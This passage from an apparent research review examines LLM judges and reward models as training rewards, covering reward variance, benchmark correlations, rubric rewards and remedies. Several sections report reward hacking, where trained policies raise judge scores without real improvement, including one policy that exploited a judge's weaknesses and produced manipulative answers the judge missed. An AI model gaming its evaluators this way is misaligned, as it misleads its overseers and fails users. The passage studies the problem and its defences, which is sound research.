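| Solution only | 66.1% | 32.2% |
| Solution with the wrong question | 65.4% | 24.0% |
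| Question with the second half of the solution removed | 64.6% | 32.6% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly assess whether the solution is coherent and fits the question, not whether it follows from the question. The Llama results are more informative because selection barely helped the Qwen model even before the question was removed. With Llama, removing the question reduced the 10-point gain from selection by about 3 points, which is more than the paper suggests by calling the effect minor.

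A more charitable reading is that the reward model can recover much of the question from the solution, which often repeats the question's numbers and conditions. Pairing a solution with the wrong question removed the whole benefit for Llama, so the reward model did use the question when it had one. Changing the numbers in the question also changed the reward a lot, as it should, because the old solution is then usually wrong.

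A coherent solution that starts from a false premise would be a better test. The "21 Guns" answer is an example, and weak judges failed on it. If a reward model scores such solutions highly, a policy can raise its reward by making its mistakes consistent.

### Judging which steps matter

Some training methods reward individual steps of reasoning, which requires a judge to recognise the steps that contributed to the result. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, compared judges' ratings with a direct measurement. They stopped a model after each step, let it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached the same final answer as in the original response. The importance of step a after the text s is the change in this probability:

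$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

V is the probability, before a step, that the model will reach its eventual answer, and Q is the same probability after the step. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error, in steps that look much alike to a reader. The first time, the probability did not change. The second time, the model found a sign error in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

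The researchers called a step consequential if it very likely changed the probability by more than 0.1. Fewer than 2% of the steps in the main test set qualified. The test responses came from Qwen3 1.7B with its reasoning mode off, and the judges were Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. A judge scored well if it ranked the consequential steps above the others. Because the labels are estimates, even perfect ratings would not get a perfect score, so the researchers used the agreement between separate sets of continuations as a ceiling. Larger judges did better, but the best, Qwen3.6 27B, reached only about a ninth of the ceiling.

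Training on measured importance helped mainly on responses with a wrong final answer, where the trained models scored 0.28 to 0.30, about half the ceiling of roughly 0.6. On responses with a correct answer, they scored at most 0.10, against a ceiling of at least 0.51. Part of the difference may come from an easy cue, since the consequential step in a wrong response is often the one that states the final answer. A trained model with 1.7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 27 billion, which suggests that the text itself contains little of the missing information.

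A step's importance in this sense differs from its correctness. If a model would almost always make a necessary calculation, writing it down barely changes the probability of the final answer, so the step counts as unimportant. A judge that rates importance badly may still check correctness well. The result suggests that methods that give credit to the steps that look decisive may credit the wrong ones.

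### How much of the link is causal

Models that are better at solving a task are usually better at judging it, but they also tend to be larger and to have had more training. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, larger PaLM 2 labellers agreed with people more often on summaries, where there is no problem to solve. A correlation across models therefore cannot separate the effect of skill at solving the task from that of general ability.

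Comparisons within one model are more informative, because size and training stay the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged much worse on questions that it answered inconsistently, and DeepSeek-GRM judged much better when it was given the answer. The DeepSeek-GRM result is the best evidence of a causal link, since only the prompt changed. Longer reasoning also improved o3-mini and the Qwen3 judges, but it gives a judge more opportunity to solve the question and to check the answers, so the improvement doesn't show which one matters.

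Other evidence shows that a model's judging can improve separately from its skill at the task. Llama 3.1 8B scored 40.9% on JudgeBench when prompted to judge, while a version that Skywork trained to judge scored 53.4%. For the 70B model, the scores were 52.3% and 57.4%, respectively. However, the trained and untrained versions were given different prompts. General reasoning training did not help Llama 3.3 70B on JudgeBench.

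Tan and colleagues see further evidence in Skywork's scalar reward model, which has the same 8-billion-parameter base and scored 62.3%. Most of its lead over the prompted judge comes from the scoring method, under which random guessing scores 50% for a scalar model and 25% for a prompted judge. If both models guessed at random whenever they could not identify the better answer, the scalar model would have identified it without guessing in about 25% of the pairs and the prompted judge in 21%.

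Being able to solve a task thus helps a model judge it most when the model has no other way to check the answer, but how much it helps relative to general ability is unknown. Chen and colleagues recommend testing how well a model solves tasks in a domain before using it as a judge there. That test can still mislead, because a model may solve questions well and judge them poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 64% of JudgeBench's coding questions but judged only 26% of the answer pairs correctly. Developers also need to test the judging itself and report accuracy separately for questions that the judge answers incorrectly.

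## Training a policy on a judge's rewards

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but during training each update changes the answers the policy writes. In Kwon and colleagues' negotiation task, training on rewards from two judges with similar label accuracy produced very different agents. Researchers have since found similar mismatches between judge accuracy and training results in experiments with language models.

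### Why a fixed test can mislead

Suppose a policy cannot solve a certain kind of problem, and all 100 of its sampled answers are wrong. The judge rejects 98 and accepts two. Its accuracy on this sample is 98%, but it rewards only wrong answers. Training makes answers like those two more likely, and after enough updates the policy may write little else. The judge's accuracy on the policy's answers would then be close to zero, although the judge has not changed.

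Another problem is the staleness Lee and colleagues described, in which the policy's answers become less and less like the judge's training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* calls this a shift from interpolation to extrapolation.

A third problem is that the judge's accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, whereas the policy's updates also depend on how far apart the scores are.

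### Accuracy and reward variance

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model can rank every pair of answers correctly and still train a policy extremely slowly. What matters besides accuracy is the reward variance, which measures how much the reward r differs between answers y that the current policy π is likely to write for a prompt x:

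$$\text{Var}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - \bar{r})^2\big]$$

Here r̄ is the average reward of those answers. Suppose a policy writes four answers equally often. Two judges score answers from 0 to 1, but judge A gives low scores only to terrible answers that this policy never writes.

| Answer | True quality | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
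| 3 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

Judge A ranks all six pairs correctly. Judge B swaps answers 2 and 3, so its accuracy is 83%. But the reward variance is 0.000125 for judge A and 0.085 for judge B. In a basic policy-gradient update, each answer's logit changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the gap between its reward and the average reward. For a small step, the average true quality then rises 22 times as much with judge B as with judge A.

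The theorem gives a minimum training time for any chosen improvement in reward, which is proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Judge B's variance is 680 times judge A's, so with everything else equal, the minimum is almost nine times as long for judge A as for judge B. GRPO's rescaling would remove most of the difference in this example, but would also magnify any noise in judge A's scores.

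To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with several reward models, using a strong public reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. One reward model ranked every pair correctly but gave scores that were close together, with a variance of 0.111. Five others had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 but ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training with an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect reward models and could start to fall.

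After one epoch, the gain in true reward correlated with reward variance at 0.83 and with accuracy on the policy's own answers at −0.28. The negative correlation depends on the choice of reward models, which included one built to have perfect accuracy but low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

Variance also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it increased its own reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in true reward.

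Reasoning could raise or lower reward variance. Suppose a judge that answers immediately gives two answers a P(Yes) of 0.6 and 0.7, for a variance of 0.0025. If reasoning leads it to reject the first and approve the second, the rewards might become 0.01 and 0.99, which raises the variance to 0.24. If it approves both, the rewards might both be 0.99, and the policy would learn nothing from the pair. Higher variance is harmful if the judge prefers the wrong answer. These effects are an inference from the variance result, since Razin and colleagues did not test reasoning judges.

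### How well benchmark scores predict trained policies

To pick the best of several finished answers, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, so a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for that task. Benchmark accuracy should therefore be a better predictor of how well a reward model picks answers than of how well it trains a policy, and the RewardBench 2 results are consistent with this.

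Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven test sets. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the average quality of its picks was 0.87. They then used 17 reward models to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Result of selection | Result of PPO |
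|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model lineage and similar prompts to the policy | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Same, but deliberately made weak | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on a different model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the published scores, RewardBench 2 and the PPO result have a correlation of 0.72 over all 17 runs, but −0.72 without the three weak reward models. A very low score is a useful warning, but among decent reward models a higher score did not lead to a better policy. The model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the policy by only 0.4 points, while one that scored 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern on other benchmarks. They advise developers to copy the training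 recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among top reward models. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly better than other benchmarks' scores with the results of both selection and PPO.

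For *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), NVIDIA trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters and used each of them to train the same policy. Larger reward models led to better results on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark, and the largest led to about 3% higher accuracy than the smallest on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems. But reward models that scored higher on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, did not always lead to better ArenaHard results.

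### How large reward hacking is and when it starts

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score J into true quality, bias B and random noise ε:

$$J(x,y) = r_{\text{true}}(x,y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Reward hacking occurs when training increases the average bias. Nobody can observe the bias directly, so researchers usually compare the training judge with a stronger one. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias only shifts the training judge's scores by a constant. A constant shift cannot explain why the stronger judge's scores fall while the training judge's scores rise.

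Problems with known answers allow a more direct measurement. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K problems. The judge received the problem and the solution but no reference answer, and gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning. The table shows the results for the larger policy on 200 held-out problems. The last column gives the training step at which the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers had risen halfway from its starting value to 100%.

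| Source of the reward | Judge's AUROC at the start | Answers accepted, start and step 150 | Policy accuracy, start and step 150 | Halfway step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.68 | 78%, 99% | 61%, 43% | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.70 | 65%, 93% | 61%, 44% | 46 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.70 | not recorded | 61%, 46.5% | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.81 | 69%, 90% | 61%, 59% | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.87 | 66%, 78% | 61%, 61% | 90 |
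| Comparison with the known answer | not applicable | not applicable | 61%, 65% | not applicable |

With every judge, the policy's accuracy stayed flat or fell. In a larger test on 500 problems, training with rewards based on the known answers improved accuracy by 5.4 points, so the training method could work with a better reward. The smaller policy made no detectable gain with either kind of reward, so it is unclear whether the method could work for that policy.

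Better judges generally accepted fewer additional wrong answers. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, the correlation between the judge's initial AUROC and the eventual depth of the hacking was −0.69. Wang also tested whether hacking depends on how much more capable the judge is than the policy. In two comparisons chosen in advance, the judge with the larger advantage was fooled sooner, in one case 3.5 times sooner. But 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of the judge's own ability from that of its advantage over the policy. The models were also small, so the step counts don't show how quickly hacking would start in a large training run.

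### When a model judges its own answers

In self-judging, the policy or a copy of it supplies the reward. This removes the need for a stronger judge, but the judge may make the same mistakes as the policy. Wang's experiment comes close to self-judging because the judge was a differently trained version of the policy's base model, Qwen2.5 1.5B. By step 150, the judge accepted 99% of the policy's answers, while the policy's accuracy had dropped by 18 points.

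Self-judging may work better when a model can recognise quality without solving a problem. Human raters found that an extra-small policy wrote better summaries after Lee and colleagues trained it with labels from a judge of the same size.

Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from their own base model or a close relative, but reward models from the policy's own lineage still trained the best policies in their PPO experiments. These were separate models trained on preference data, so the result does not show that a copy of the policy without that training would be a good judge.

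It also matters whether the judge stays frozen. If the judge is the current policy, each update can change the standard as well as the answers, as happened with the confidence-based rewards in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

### Rubrics as rewards

For open-ended tasks, many developers now give the judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for the particular prompt. The judge decides whether each criterion applies, and a program combines the decisions. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, give this formula:

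$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k, and g is 1 if the judge decides the criterion applies and 0 if not. Criteria with negative weights describe faults. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 5 to naming the main warning sign, 3 to saying when to see a doctor, and −2 to recommending an unnecessary drug. An answer that names the sign, doesn't say when to see a doctor, and recommends no drug scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7.

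*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that checking an answer against a known result is a special case of this method with a single criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining known answers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions gave better results than either alone.

Judges also do better with yes-or-no criteria than with fine grades. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 72B graded students' short science answers with 76% accuracy when there were two possible grades and 57% when there were five. Agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so the drop isn't only because lucky matches are less likely with more grades.

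Mahmoud and colleagues measured how reliable rubric rewards remain during training. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 steps, they counted the criteria that the training judge had newly credited but that all three members of a separate panel (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) rejected.

With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise over time. The medical results were similar for policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the last checkpoint.

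A strong judge cannot make up for something missing from its rubric. Strong judges preferred the trained policy to the original model when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model when they judged without it. After training, the policy's answers were more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning judges as training signals

Two studies from 2026 trained policies with both kinds of judge on tasks without checkable answers, and they reached opposite conclusions.

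In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b as a reference judge to label training data for smaller Qwen3 judges. The non-reasoning judges learned only the scores, while the main reasoning judges first imitated the reference judge's written reasoning and then trained with reinforcement learning. The researchers then used the smaller judges' scores, from 0 to 9, as rewards to train three policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps.

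| Training judge | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's score for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.878 | Rose, then fell |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4B, imitation first | 0.859 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, imitation first | 0.893 | Kept rising |

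Agreement on the fixed test did not predict these outcomes. The non-reasoning judge with rubrics agreed with the reference judge more than either successful reasoning judge did, but its policies still ended in reward hacking. Larger non-reasoning judges raised the peak and delayed the decline but did not prevent it. Longer reasoning helped. Judges that wrote about 980 tokens trained higher-scoring policies than judges that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote only about 43 led to more severe hacking.

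The reference judge's scores for policies trained with the successful reasoning judges rose slowly until around step 700 to 1,000, then rose sharply. But when Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from one of these policies, a Llama 3.1 8B model, they found that it consistently exploited weaknesses in the reference judge instead of doing what users had asked. The same policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard-V2, as judged by GPT-4.1. Training with the reasoning judges had therefore produced a policy that two stronger judges overrated, even though neither had supplied its rewards.

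In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied creative writing. Their reference judge, a Qwen3 32B model trained on Reddit votes for stories, gave verdicts without reasoning and matched the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They trained smaller judges on the reference judge's labels, some to answer directly and some to reason first. The smaller judges then compared new pairs of stories from the policy, which learned from their verdicts through DPO.

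The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size on the fixed test, but the direct judges trained policies with higher peak ratings from the reference judge in seven of eight matched comparisons. When the judge and policy each had 4 billion parameters, the policy peaked at 961 Elo points with the direct judge and 803 with the reasoning judge. On the usual Elo scale, a policy with that lead would win about 71% of comparisons. By step 460, the policy trained with the reasoning judge had dropped to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had received no training. Earlier, less accurate checkpoints of some reasoning judges also trained better policies than later checkpoints did.

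The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, and judges trained that way also led to reward hacking in Liu and colleagues' study. In both studies, the more successful judges were those trained most closely on the reference judge's output. They imitated its reasoning in one study and its direct verdicts in the other. They may have done better partly because they shared the reference judge's preferences, including its mistakes. Raychev and colleagues caution that their ranking depends on the reference judge and is not a general result about human preferences. A smaller follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive.

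A third comparison found only a small difference. *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026) introduces LatentRM, a scalar reward model that learns to reason before it scores. After 100 steps of GRPO, a separate judge, Qwen3.7-plus, preferred the policy trained with LatentRM to one trained with an ordinary scalar model in 58.5% of comparisons, and to one trained with a generative reward model in 51.5%. Both figures are corrected for length.

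Training with a reasoning judge also takes a lot of compute. Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run the judge as to train the policy. When the judge compared answers in pairs instead of scoring each one alone, training took about six times as long.

### Remedies

A reference answer is the strongest protection when one exists. In Wang's experiment, a program that compared the final number with the known answer improved the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, and no judge produced a comparable gain. When correct answers vary in wording, a judge can make the same comparison. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested frontier judges that were very good at this, but did not train a policy on the verdicts.

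Another remedy is to train the judge on the policy's own answers and update it as the policy changes. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model only on pairs of answers from the starting policy and another only on pairs from other models. The first ranked 66.0% of the starting policy's pairs correctly and the second 58.7%, and the first had twice the reward variance. Reward models that were accurate on other models' answers but not on the policy's own tended to cause reward hacking. These results support training the judge on the starting policy's answers before training the policy. They don't test updating the judge as the policy changes, though a reward model that was never updated failed on NetHack in Klissarov and colleagues' experiments.

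Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists ensembles of reward models among the common remedies, and Liu and colleagues recommend them for future work. The benefit may be limited, though, because in Liu and colleagues' own results one policy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, two models from the same developer. Repeated votes from a single judge protect less, because they share its errors. Raychev and colleagues found that using 5 or 16 votes brought only modest gains on the fixed test, and they used one vote per ordering in training to save computation.

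Developers can also change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* removes a random subset of the criteria at every training step. *RubricArmor* looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training starts.

Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model did not prevent reward hacking in the one test Liu and colleagues ran. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with a 14-billion-parameter non-reasoning judge and saw similar hacking at every penalty weight they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1. The reference judge still failed to detect manipulative answers after they added rules against them to its prompt.

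If developers cannot prevent hacking, they can try to stop training before it does much damage. The training reward is a poor guide to when to stop, because under Mahmoud and colleagues' weak judge it kept rising almost to the end of training. They propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and a program measures how much less probable those answers become when the rubric is removed. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four training runs, the signal's correlation with the panel's scores was between 0.91 and 0.97, and it peaked within 100 steps of when the scores did. But the panel used the same rubric, so developers cannot expect the signal to reveal faults that the rubric does not mention.
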